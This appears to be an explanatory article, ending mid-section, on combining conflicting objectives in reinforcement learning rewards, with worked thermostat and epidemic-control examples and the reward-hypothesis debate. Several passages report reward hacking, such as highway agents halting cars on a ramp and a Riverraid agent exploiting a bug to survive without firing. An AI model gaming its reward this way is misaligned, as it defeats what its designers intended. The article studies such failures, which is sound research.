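# Combining conflicting objectives in one reward: weights, thresholds and the risk of degenerate behaviour

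## What a reward with several objectives is, and how it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a number it receives after each step. The reward function is the rule that sets this number. Most practical tasks have more than one aim. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir whose operator wants hydroelectric power, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. The agent usually receives a single number for all the aims together, so somebody has to decide how much of one aim is worth giving up for more of another. This decision affects what the agent learns and is easy to get wrong.

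### A thermostat as a learning agent

A thermostat that runs a heat pump shows the parts. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained such agents on a detailed simulation of a house in Brussels with floor heating. Every 15 minutes the agent chooses an action: how hard the compressor runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The state is the condition of the house and its surroundings at that moment. The agent sees only part of it, 27 numbers that include the gap between the room temperature and the comfort limits, the time and the weather forecast. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. After each step the agent receives this reward:

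reward = −(energy used) − *w* × (degrees outside the comfort band)

Both terms are penalties, so no score can be better than zero. The weight *w* sets how much a cold or overheated room counts relative to a unit of energy.

The agent learns to make the return large, not the reward of any one step. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task, here a week of simulated weather). Later rewards usually count for less, because designers multiply them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. Small differences in this factor matter when actions have slow effects. Liebeskind and colleagues tried values from 0.97 to 0.999. A day has 96 steps, so with a factor of 0.97 a cold room this time tomorrow counts for about 5% as much as a cold room now, and with 0.999 it counts for about 91% as much. An agent with the lower factor has much less reason to spend energy today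 on tomorrow's comfort.

### Opposing objectives and the Pareto front

Two objectives conflict when the actions that raise one score lower the other. Keeping a room warm in winter, for example, uses electricity. Public health and economic activity can also conflict during an epidemic, and a reward function published in 2022 adds a score for each. The conflict is rarely total, though. A poor controller can waste energy and still leave the room cold, in which case both scores can be improved.

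The table gives four results from the Brussels house, averaged over three test fortnights. One kelvin-hour (K h) of discomfort is one degree outside the comfort band for one hour. The planner uses a model of the house to compute a cheap heating plan for the next 24 hours. The conventional controller tracks a set temperature.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (K h) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
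| Learning agent, *w* = 2 | 2.11 | 13.06 | On the front |
| Planner, *w* = 2 | 2.16 | 6.47 | On the front |
| Planner, comfort as a limit | 2.30 | 4.34 | On the front |
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.06 | Dominated |

One outcome dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The other three controllers all dominate the conventional one on energy and discomfort because they use less energy and cause less discomfort, so someone who cares only about these two objectives has no reason to choose it. The conventional controller's weakness is that it has no forecast of when the comfort band will tighten, and about half of its discomfort falls in the two hours after the band changes.

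The remaining three outcomes form the Pareto front of this small table: none of them can improve on one objective without getting worse on the other. Comfort also gets dearer along the front. Going from the learning agent to the first planner avoids 6.59 K h for an extra 0.05 kWh/m². Going on to the second planner avoids only 2.13 K h for an extra 0.14, nearly nine times as much energy for each kelvin-hour. (The first step is the less certain one, since the learning agent's discomfort varied by about 6 K h between training runs.)

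A designer can use a Pareto front to rule out some outcomes, but not to choose among the rest. Hayes and colleagues state formally that when each policy has several scores, the scores alone give only a partial ordering, and picking a best policy takes further information about what people prefer. A rule for combining the scores supplies that information, whether or not the designer thinks of it that way.

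### Four ways to combine the scores

The most common rule for combining objectives is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective's score by a fixed weight and adds the results. The weights determine how much of one objective is worth giving up to gain more of another. *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) sets the weight in its reward for a car's heating and cooling system so that a 1% improvement in comfort is worth 300 watts of power.

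A threshold gate gives a reward while some quantity stays within a limit, and zero otherwise. A thermostat with such a gate might receive its energy-saving score only while the room is inside the comfort band. The car-cabin reward has a similar step in its comfort term. The penalty is zero within one degree of 24 °C and one point anywhere else, so 26 °C is penalised as much as 35 °C.

A constraint is a limit that the policy must meet, separate from the reward it maximises. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, describes a case in which a rule outside the agent guarantees the required ventilation whatever policy the agent has learned. The reward therefore needs no weight for air quality.

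Designers can also make further gains on an objective count for less. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark covering thousands of simulated buildings, penalises the square of the distance from the target temperature. Moving a room from three degrees off target to two removes five units of penalty, while moving it from one degree to zero removes one. The agent therefore puts most of its effort into the rooms furthest from their target, even though the reward is still a weighted sum of comfort and energy.

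### What the designer wants and what the designer writes

All of these rules combine scores that somebody has already chosen, and those scores may be poor measures of what the designer wants. What the designer wants, whether or not it is written down, is the true objective, and the reward actually written is the proxy reward. For the thermostat, the true objective includes people feeling comfortable, which depends on humidity and air movement as well as temperature. The reward in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses temperature alone because the test building lacks the other sensors. It applies no penalty between 20 and 26 °C, so a muggy room at 25 °C gets a perfect comfort score.

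Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true objective. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) attribute it to real tasks having many desiderata, which often conflict. They divide the mistakes into three kinds, using road traffic as an example. A designer may choose the right objectives but weight them wrongly, for instance by giving carbon emissions too little weight relative to travel time. A designer may measure the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of average commute time. Or a designer may measure only part of the system. A city that monitors only its highways, for example, can push congestion onto local streets.

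A misspecified reward does harm when the agent exploits it. This is called reward hacking, and it means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective. Pan and colleagues trained policies to control cars joining a highway. The proxy was average speed, and the true aims included short commutes. Some of the policies stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because traffic on the main road, where most of the vehicles were, no longer had to slow down to let cars in. But the average commute got longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

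*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies one way and the true objective ranks them the other way, however small the loss. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but no change that raises its reward leaves fewer rooms clean. Leaving something out of a reward therefore does not always make it hackable, and in this example it depends on how much the omitted part matters relative to the part that remains.

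*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy trained on the proxy as reward hacking when it earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. This can conflict with the definition from Skalse and colleagues. If a policy drops from excellent to fair on the true objective while its proxy score rises, that is a reversal in their sense, but the policy may still beat a mediocre base policy.

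A degenerate policy scores well on the written reward through trivial behaviour that the designer did not want. In the video game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without firing a shot. Such inaction, in which an agent takes no action or the least penalised one whatever the situation, is the degenerate policy to expect whenever the reward penalises acting.

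### A bad optimum and a failure to learn

An agent that does nothing may have found the best policy under its reward, or it may have failed to find a better one. These two faults produce the same behaviour but need different fixes.

The published totals for the Brussels thermostat show that too low a weight on discomfort makes it optimal not to heat the house. On the scale that Liebeskind and colleagues use, each kWh/m² of energy over a fortnight adds 48 to the total cost and each kelvin-hour of discomfort adds *w*. Leaving the heat pump off uses no energy and causes 2,390 K h of discomfort. The first planner in the table uses 2.16 kWh/m² and causes 6.47 K h. With *w* at 2, the total cost is about 117 for the planner and 4,780 for not heating. With *w* at 0.02, it is about 104 for the planner and 48 for not heating. Liebeskind and colleagues also report that not heating has the lowest total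 cost of any policy at low weights. A better learning algorithm would not help, since it would only find that policy more reliably.

At a weight of about 0.07, the same sums favour heating, by roughly 104 to 168. The learning agents had begun to heat at lower weights, but the planner still left the heat pump off at this one. The house was just as cold, even though the reward favoured heating. The likely reason is that the planner looks only 24 hours ahead, which limits how far it can trade energy now against comfort later. Liebeskind and colleagues give this explanation for the planner's behaviour in general.

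Learning agents can have a similar fault. *GEP-PG* (2018) describes a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The agent receives 100 for reaching the top and loses up to 0.1 per step for accelerating. Reaching the top after 500 steps at full throttle would still give a net reward of 50, so standing still is not the best policy. But until the car first reaches the top, the agent experiences only the penalty for accelerating, and each update pushes it towards stopping. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) showed that learning can settle on a poor solution of this kind even in a very simple control problem.

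The cleanest demonstration comes from Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. Their agent has to find an invisible path across a grid, and every step off the path sends it back. Without a penalty for wrong steps, six network designs succeeded in 6% to 20% of test episodes. The experimenters then charged 1/128 of a point for each wrong step, too little to change which policy was best. All six designs fell to 0%. An exploration bonus, an extra payment for observations that are new to the agent, brought the five designs with memory back to between 13% and 59%. (Such a bonus is itself a change to the reward, and these bonuses carry no guarantee of leaving the best policy as it was.)

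A designer can often tell a bad reward from a failure of learning by using the written reward to score a policy they would have preferred. If that policy scores lower than the agent's, the reward is at fault. If it scores higher, the agent has failed to find a policy that the reward already favours, and changing the weights may be the wrong fix. Both faults can occur together, because an agent may fall short of an optimum that was itself bad.

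### Where designers disagree

There are three broad positions on how to design such rewards:

- Weigh the objectives and add them, with weights fixed in advance or chosen after seeing the available trade-offs.
- Use limits and diminishing returns, so that a large gain on one objective cannot pay for ruin on another.
- Treat any written reward as an imperfect guide, and restrict how far the agent may pursue it.

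They part on three questions:

- When an agent does nothing, is inaction the best policy under its reward, or has the agent failed to learn?
- Can a sum mislead an agent even when each reward in it is sound?
- Does a stronger optimiser make a flawed reward do more damage?

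## A worked case: an epidemic reward that adds a health score to an economic score

Epidemic control became a popular test for reinforcement learning during the COVID-19 pandemic. The agent acts as a health authority, and a simulator computes how the disease responds to its restrictions. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reviews 19 studies that use reinforcement learning to control infectious diseases, several of which have to weigh health against the economy. One design from 2020 uses a weighted sum that penalises days of lockdown and infections with a weight of 1 each, and deaths with a weight of 2.5.

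Chadi and Mousannif (2022), in *A Reinforcement Learning Based Decision Support Tool for Epidemic Control*, also add a health score to an economic score, but they gate the sum with a threshold. Newer epidemic rewards take other forms, but this one is still worth working through because the arithmetic fits on a page and a second group reused it with different results.

### The formula

At each step the agent sets the intensity of seven interventions, each from 0 to 1: travel restrictions, lockdown, remote work and teaching, masks, testing, healthcare capacity and vaccination. The simulator returns the new infections and deaths, and the reward follows from these rules:

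health score = (TI − new infections) / TI while infections are below TI and deaths are below TD, otherwise 0

economic score = 1 − weighted average intensity of the seven interventions

reward = health score + economic score if both are above 0, otherwise 0

TI and TD are the limits on infections and deaths. Suppose TI is 25 and the simulator returns 10 new infections, deaths below TD and an average intervention intensity of 0.3. The health score is 0.6, the economic score is 0.7 and the reward is 1.3. With 25 infections, the reward would be 0. The maximum reward for any step is 2, which would require the epidemic to vanish without any intervention.

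The formula has no explicit weight between health and the economy, but TI acts as one. Each infection lowers the health score by 1/TI, which is 0.04 when TI is 25. With equal weights, a full-strength lockdown lowers the economic score by one seventh, or about 0.14. A day of lockdown therefore lowers the reward as much as 3.6 infections do. If TI were 250, it would lower the reward as much as 36 infections. A designer who raises TI to loosen the limit on infections also makes each infection count for less, perhaps without meaning to.

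Deaths affect the reward only at their limit, TD. With TD at 2, a day with one death gives the same reward as a day with none if infections are equal. The limit also relies on simulated deaths, which match real records less closely than simulated infections do. Chadi and Mousannif compared the simulator's output with daily records from ten Moroccan cities and found an average correlation of 0.61 for infections but only 0.27 for deaths.

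The economic score in effect measures how much the authority intervenes. It leaves out the output lost when people are ill or dead. Another design in the review by Liu and colleagues includes this loss by assuming that infectious and dead people contribute nothing to the economy. Chadi and Mousannif suggest using economic studies to make their score more realistic.

They describe the two scores as "inversely proportional", and Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023) repeat the phrase in *Epidemic Decision-making System Based Federated Reinforcement Learning*, which reuses the reward. That would mean that doubling one score halves the other, but the economic score is linear in the intensities and does not depend on infections. The scores are opposed for some interventions but not all. Extra hospital beds lower the economic score without preventing infections, so an agent that cuts them can raise the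 economic score without lowering the health score, as long as deaths stay under the limit.

### One intervention on one day

A simplified version shows what the formula favours. The example is invented and comes from neither paper. Suppose that there is one intervention, with intensity *a* between 0 and 1, and that it prevents 80% of infections at full strength. If *I0* people would be infected with no intervention, the number who are infected is *I0*(1 − 0.8*a*). TI is 25 and deaths stay under their limit. While both scores are positive:

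reward = (25 − *I0*(1 − 0.8*a*)) / 25 + (1 − *a*)

= 2 − *I0*/25 + (0.032 × *I0* − 1) × *a*

The reward is linear in *a*, so more intervention either always raises it or always lowers it, depending on the sign of the last bracket, which changes when *I0* is 31.25. The best choice is the weakest intervention that passes the gate in a smaller outbreak and the strongest intervention in a larger one. An intermediate level is best only if the gate begins there.

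With *I0* at 20, infections are under the limit even without intervention. The reward is 1.2 with no intervention and falls towards 0.84 as the intervention approaches full strength.

With *I0* at 30, doing nothing gives a reward of 0 because it leaves infections five above the limit of 25. At an intervention intensity of about 0.21, infections drop just below the limit and the reward jumps to about 0.79. It then declines very slowly as intensity increases, reaching 0.76 near full strength. The best policy is therefore to intervene just enough to get below the limit. Near-full intervention would reduce infections to about 6, so this policy allows about 19 more infections in exchange for 0.03 more reward.

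With *I0* at 40, the gate opens at about 0.47 and the reward rises from 0.53 to 0.68 as the intervention gets stronger. The agent should get as close to full strength as it can without reaching it, because at full strength the economic score is 0, so the gate shuts and the reward drops to 0.

When *I0* is 150, even the full-strength action leaves 30 infections. Every action gives 0, so the agent can't learn that 30 infections are better than 150.

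Without the gate, the health score can go below zero and the agent always receives the sum. The table compares the best choices, with the reward in brackets.

| Infections with no intervention | Best choice with the gate | Best choice without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No intervention (1.20) | No intervention (1.20) |
| 30 | Just enough to pass, about 0.21 (0.79) | No intervention (0.80) |
| 40 | Almost full strength (0.68) | Full strength (0.68) |
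| 150 | All choices equal (0) | Full strength (−0.20) |

The gate helps at 30 infections, where the plain sum would favour inaction, but it does harm at 150. There, the plain sum rises from −4 with no intervention to −0.2 at full strength, which gives the agent a strong reason to act, and the gate replaces all these values with zeros.

Removing only half of the gate would be worse than keeping it all or removing it all. If the health score still stopped at 0 but the agent always received the sum of the two scores, doing nothing would give at least 1 however large the outbreak, and no intervention in this example would ever give more. So once Chadi and Mousannif had decided to stop the health score at 0, they needed the second condition.

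Inaction looks better over a single day than over an episode. Suppose each infection today leads to 1.5 potential infections tomorrow, and the outbreak starts with 20 potential infections. An agent that does nothing gets a reward of 1.2 today but faces 30 potential infections tomorrow, when it can get at most 0.79, for a total of 1.99. An agent that intervenes at almost full strength gets 0.84 today and faces only 6 potential infections tomorrow, when it can stop intervening and get 1.76, for a total of 2.60. The agent should therefore intervene at once unless it heavily discounts the next day's reward.

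### What the trained agents did

Chadi and Mousannif trained agents with three algorithms. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns one action for each situation and explores by adding random noise to it. Its successor, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), keeps two estimates of an action's value and uses the lower one. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns a probability distribution over actions, so it explores without added noise, and it limits how far each update can move the policy.

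The first experiment used eight pairs of limits, from loose to strict. DDPG earned reward on the two loosest pairs but none from the third pair (TI = 100, TD = 10) onward. TD3 earned reward on all but the strictest pair (TI = 2, TD = 1). PPO earned reward on all eight, though it needed more training steps as the limits tightened. PPO also ran faster, taking 6 minutes for 180,000 steps, while the other two took about 57 minutes each.

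PPO found policies with positive reward under every pair of limits, so zero was never the best possible total, and the agents that scored it had failed to learn. The tuning runs, which used the loose limits of 250 infections and 25 deaths, support this reading. On the same reward, five of the eight DDPG settings scored zero or close to it, as did one of eight for TD3 and three of eight for PPO. One of the changes that left DDPG at or near zero was reducing its exploration noise. We would expect this from a gate, because an agent that starts on the wrong side of it and explores too little receives only zero rewards.

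However, agents can reach a total of zero in different ways. Doing nothing in a large outbreak gives zero, as does any half-measure that leaves infections above the limit. Running all seven interventions at full strength also gives zero, because the economic score is then 0. Chadi and Mousannif do not describe what the failed agents chose.

The paper describes a successful PPO agent that, with equal weights, TI at 25 and TD at 2, maximised travel restrictions, lockdown, remote work and masks, and kept the other three interventions as low as possible. This was a very strict lockdown. On the paper's scale, an intensity above 0.75 means no travel between cities, one person per family allowed out, only essential jobs done in person and all teaching at a distance. The published plot covers 12 months.

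The gate probably explains why. Zhou and colleagues use a population of 100,000 with the same limit of 25 infections, as does the example code for *MorEpiSim*, Chadi and Mousannif's software library. The simulator multiplies the population by a transmission rate to get new infections, so the rate must be below 0.00025 for the agent to receive any reward. With no measures in place, the published formula gives a rate of about 0.12 at the density in those settings, which means about 12,000 new infections in one step. The rate falls in proportion to the average intensity of the four measures that the agent maximised, and that average must exceed 99% to open the gate. Raising the measures from there to full strength increases the health score by up to one point and lowers the economic score by about a thousandth of a point.

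If the 2022 runs used a region of similar size, the agent had found what the reward favours. The other three interventions do little to reduce new infections, so cutting them clearly raises the reward. But the same arithmetic means the agent had very little to balance, because the limit on infections had already determined how much economic activity to give up.

Equal weights also make a mask rule as costly as a lockdown. Chadi and Mousannif therefore tried a second set of weights that made travel restrictions and lockdown much more costly than other measures, as they might be in a region that depends on tourism. The agent then learned a more varied policy, with more healthcare capacity and more vaccination.

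The agent's episodic reward (the return without discounting) fell from the 500s to the 350s. Chadi and Mousannif take the fall as a sign of how hard epidemic control is. But the two totals come from different reward functions, and some fall was likely whatever the agent did. Under equal weights, a policy that runs four of the seven measures at full strength, including travel restrictions and lockdown, has an economic score of 3/7, or about 0.43. If those two measures each had a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 1, the same policy would score 0.2. Finding out whether the agent had become worse at its task would require scoring both policies under the same weights.

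A further experiment raised the economic side of the gate. The agent received nothing unless its economic score exceeded a threshold, Te, which had been 0 until then. PPO needed more training as Te rose, and at about 0.5 it stopped earning any reward. Chadi and Mousannif present this as the point where their model failed. The 3/7 figure suggests another explanation. If staying under 25 infections takes four of seven equally weighted measures at nearly full strength, the economic score cannot rise much above 0.43, and no policy at all can satisfy a Te of 0.5. A better algorithm would then have scored zero as well. (This assumes equal weights and, again, a region of about 100,000 people.)

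The last experiment simulated unpredictable compliance by randomly reducing the effect of the same four measures at each step. As the maximum possible reduction increased, training PPO became harder and its results varied more. Such noise is more troublesome with a hard limit, because the same action can meet the limit one day and break it the next.

### An easier gate, and the case against it

Chadi and Mousannif also tried a gate based on the transmission rate instead of infections and deaths. The agent receives the sum of the two scores whenever the rate is below a threshold. All three algorithms learned in far fewer steps, and DDPG and TD3 in particular did better. The agent observes the transmission rate directly, which makes the link between its actions and the reward easier to find.

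They still preferred the harder version, for two reasons. First, they argue that a trivial reward tends to produce a trivial policy. Under the easier gate, an agent would learn to invest only in the measures that directly lower the transmission rate, whereas the original offers several ways to score well and so allows a more flexible policy. Second, they point out that a low transmission rate can still mean many infections in a large population.

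Their own results count against the first argument. Under the original reward with equal weights, the agent maximised exactly the four measures that lower the transmission rate and neglected the others. The more varied policy appeared only when they changed the economic weights.

The second argument is stronger. With a threshold of 0.01 and a population of 100,000, the gate would open even with nearly 1,000 new infections. The health score would then be 0, but the easier rule no longer requires it to be positive, so the agent would still collect the economic score. Its best policy might be to keep infections just under the permitted rate and let the outbreak continue. A designer could prevent much of this by setting the threshold to the limit on infections divided by the population. For 25 infections in 100,000 people, that gives 0.00025, which is almost the original condition, apart from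 reinfections and deaths, and would probably be about as hard to satisfy.

Another remedy is to give the agent an informative reward at every step. *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses data from the UK's COVID-19 epidemic, does this by combining a health reward and an economic reward, to avoid the training difficulties that sparse rewards cause. The economic reward subtracts the costs of testing, quarantine and lockdown, and assumes that infected, quarantined and dead people produce nothing. A large outbreak therefore lowers the economic score too, so the two objectives conflict less than in the 2022 design.

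### The same reward in a second study

Zhou and colleagues wanted provinces to learn from one another without sharing their epidemic data. In their system, each province trains its own agent, and a server averages the agents' parameters into a global model and sends it back. They simulated ten provinces and picked five for training in each of 20 rounds. They used the three algorithms from 2022 and added A2C (advantage actor-critic), which, like PPO, learns probabilities for actions. For comparison, they also trained one central agent with each algorithm. The table gives the cumulative rewards.

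| Algorithm | Global model | Central agent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 428.5 | 438.94 |
| A2C | 479.99 | 479.99 |
| TD3 | 479.99 | 479.99 |
| DDPG | 479.82 | 0.0 |

The DDPG row is the most informative because the algorithm and the reward are the same in both columns, yet the central agent earned nothing while the other version reached 479.82. The central agent's zero was therefore a failure to learn. Zhou and colleagues credit the other version's success to the provinces exploring separately, since once one agent has found a good region, averaging spreads what it learned to the rest. This makes sense for a reward with large flat areas of zero. But part of the gap could be luck, because they give a single figure for each model with no spread between runs, and the 2022 tuning runs showed how easily DDPG moves between success and zero.

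The ranking of the algorithms also changed. PPO clearly performed best in 2022, but here it has the lowest total of all the models that learned anything. The best algorithm for this reward seems to depend on details of the set-up.

It is unclear how close 479.99 is to the best possible total. One step can give at most 2, but neither paper states the number of steps in an episode, and the documentation for *MorEpiSim* says only that an episode runs until the simulator signals its end. The total would fit 336 steps at 10/7 each, the reward for four measures at full strength with almost no infections, but it would fit 240 steps at the maximum of 2 equally well. Two different algorithms reached the same total to two decimal places, which suggests that they found the same policy, or at least equally good ones.

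Zhou and colleagues report rewards and the speed of learning, but not the interventions that the agents chose. An official could not tell from a total of 479.99 whether the system recommends a year of lockdown. Reporting is a wider problem in this field. In *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, a review of studies published between 2014 and 2025, Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026) describe the evidence as fragmented across different models and styles of reporting.

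Neither of the two papers reports an agent that learned to do nothing, but Chen and Zilka (2025) do, in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*. Their design has no gate and no fixed sum. The agent receives separate scores for infections, deaths and economic loss, and the user chooses the balance it aims for. They ran it for 50 simulated days on a scaled-down UK population, with closures, quarantine and vaccination each on a scale from 0 to 10.

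When Chen and Zilka asked for a balance between health and the economy, the agent kept all three measures below 3. When they asked for the fastest fall in infections, it began with strict measures and eased them as cases declined. When they asked only for the smallest economic loss, it dropped every intervention, and infections and deaths rose to several times their level under the other settings. Their formula for economic loss counts closures and quarantine but not vaccination, so dropping vaccination did not reduce the calculated loss.

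## First position: weigh the objectives and add them, before or after seeing the trade-offs

Supporters of the first position combine the objectives in a weighted sum. Some set the weights before training, while others train many policies and choose one after comparing their trade-offs.

### The case for a single number

The broadest argument for this position is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004. The hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward.

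Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that maximising a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill. They say little about opposing objectives, only that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", along with trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

Their best example is the board game Go. The program AlphaZero received no reward until the end of a game, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Nobody told it how to weigh attack against defence, or territory against influence, but it learned to balance them because each mattered only as far as it helped to win. This works when all the objectives serve one final aim. In an epidemic, no final score determines how much health and economic activity are each worth, so somebody has to choose the weights.

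Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences a single reward can express. They list five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them. Declining to compare them is not an option.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers a short lockdown to a long one also prefers a 50% chance of the short one to a 50% chance of the long one, if the other half of the gamble is the same.
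- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the designer's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome can be so bad that even the smallest chance of it is unacceptable.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. The past can shrink the gap but cannot reverse it.

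They prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when some reward, computed from the latest step alone and combined with a suitable discount factor, produces the same ranking. The first four are the classic conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which guarantee a number for each complete history. The fifth allows that number to be split into rewards for single steps.

The single number guaranteed by the theorem need not be a weighted sum of the designer's scores, but it must be one if the designer cares only about the average score on each objective. Tossing a coin between two policies gives average scores halfway between theirs, and under the first four conditions the value of the coin toss is also halfway between their values. Value must therefore change linearly with the average scores, which makes it a weighted sum of them. So anyone who rejects weighted sums must either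 reject one of the conditions or care about something other than averages.

There are respectable reasons to do either. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who accepts the reward hypothesis can't encode goals that are incomparable or incommensurable, as some people think justice and mercy are. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average violates independence. Suppose an official wants the best economy with at most 100 deaths on average. Plan A leads to 90 deaths and a weak economy, and plan B leads to 110 deaths and a strong one, so the official chooses A. If each plan instead has a 50% chance of being replaced by a cautious plan that leads to 50 deaths, the averages fall to 70 and 80. Both are within the limit, so the official switches to the option that includes B.

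*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no step-by-step reward of this kind. In one example, which Bowling and colleagues also discuss, the agent must take different actions in two situations, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which situation. The right action in one situation depends on what the agent does in the other, so the fifth condition fails. The designer can often fix this easily by adding the missing piece of history to what the agent observes.

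### The case for keeping the scores apart

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a direct reply to Silver and colleagues. It argues that the agent should receive a separate score for each objective and combine the scores by whatever rule people choose.

Part of their argument is about preferences that no single number can represent, such as strict priority, where any gain on one objective outweighs every possible gain on another. Strict priority breaks the continuity condition, though a designer can often imitate it with a large weight. If the economic score runs from 0 to 1 and each death subtracts 2 points, a plan with fewer deaths always wins when the outcomes are certain. The imitation fails under uncertainty, because cutting the chance of one death by 1 in 1,000 is worth only 0.002 points, which a small economic loss can outweigh. Many officials would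 accept that trade-off, so the large weight is closer to what they want than strict priority is.

Their point about changing priorities is harder to answer. An agent that has observed only the sum of a health score and an economic score has no record of how much came from each, so it has to learn again if a new government cares more about the economy. An agent that observes the scores separately can learn about several possible priorities at once and switch between them quickly.

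Separate scores also make decisions easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. If it had a single reward, it might report that swerving would have lowered the expected total by 3.451, and the owner would learn very little from that. A robot with separate scores could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute either that estimate or the priority given to avoiding the dog.

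The two sides also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case, while Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is just a list of scores with one entry. The result from Bowling and colleagues makes this dispute much less important. If a designer's preferences are fixed and meet the five conditions, a single reward can represent them without losing anything. A single reward is less useful to a designer who does not yet know their preferences or expects them to change.

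### Weights as rates of exchange

The ratio between two weights sets how much of one score the agent should give up for a unit of the other, so a weight means little on its own.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, describe a pandemic reward in these terms. Pan and colleagues had designed it for their study of misspecified rewards. The agent sets a level of restrictions from 0 to 4 and pays this penalty at every step:

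penalty = 10 × (share of people in critical condition) + 0.1 × (level / 4)^1.5 + 0.02 × (change in level)

A rise of one percentage point in the share of people who are critically ill adds 0.1 to the penalty, the same as the strictest restrictions. For each restriction level, the table gives the number of critically ill people, in a population of 100,000, that would add the same penalty for one step.

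| Restriction level | Penalty per step | Equivalent number of critically ill people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 125 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 354 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 650 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

Each extra level adds a larger penalty than the one before, rising from the equivalent of 125 people for the first to about 350 for the last. Changing the level by one carries the same penalty as having 200 critically ill people for one step, which discourages the agent from switching back and forth.

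Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also had a language model describe the same reward as a careful official might. The description was "public health is the priority, but not at any cost." Few people would guess a rate of 1,000 critically ill people from that sentence. An advantage of the first position is that someone without training in machine learning can look at the rate and object to it.

A second pandemic reward in the paper adds a political penalty for tightening restrictions when the virus is rare. The same check shows that if nobody is infected, raising the restriction level by one loses 10 points, as much as having the entire population in critical condition for one step. Perhaps the penalty was meant to forbid such a move outright, but anyone who reads only the weights, both of which are 10, could easily miss this odd result.

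A rate of exchange between objectives determines which trades the agent will accept, but not how much of each objective it will achieve. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a power system whose designer wants to double average output. Doubling the weight on output will not generally do this, because the result also depends on which trades are possible in the system. The designer usually has to train the agent to find out what a given set of weights will produce.

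The right weights can also depend on circumstances. Vamplew and colleagues note that some brain regions may compare food, drink and other goods on something like a common scale, but that their relative values shift as an animal gets hungry or thirsty. They take this as evidence against a single objective. A designer could reply that the weights in a single objective can also vary with the situation, as long as the agent observes whatever the weights depend on.

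### Rescaling a score changes its weight

Because a weight multiplies a score, changing the score's units changes the rate of exchange. In the pandemic reward, the critical share is a fraction with a weight of 10, so a rise of one percentage point lowers the reward by 0.1. If a programmer switched to percentages and left the weight at 10, the same rise would lower the reward by 10, and each critically ill person would count for a hundred times as much.

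Normalising scores can have the same effect less visibly. Suppose a designer divides each of the two penalties by its largest value in trial runs, so that both run from 0 to 1, and gives them equal weights. If the worst trial outbreak put 0.5% of people in critical condition, the strictest restrictions are penalised as heavily as 500 critically ill people in 100,000. If the worst outbreak reached 5%, they are penalised as heavily as 5,000. The trial runs have set the rate in both cases, even though the equal weights look neutral. Similarly, the infection limit in the 2022 epidemic reward also sets how much each infection counts.

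A designer can use the objectives' ranges to choose their weights. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains language models that search for information. Its reward combines a score for the answer with a bonus for finding useful material, both between 0 and 1. The bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a fully correct answer always earns a higher reward than a completely wrong one.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

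People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to state the rate at which they would trade one objective for another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such comparisons to set weights without running the agent or its simulator, which helps when trial runs are slow or dangerous.

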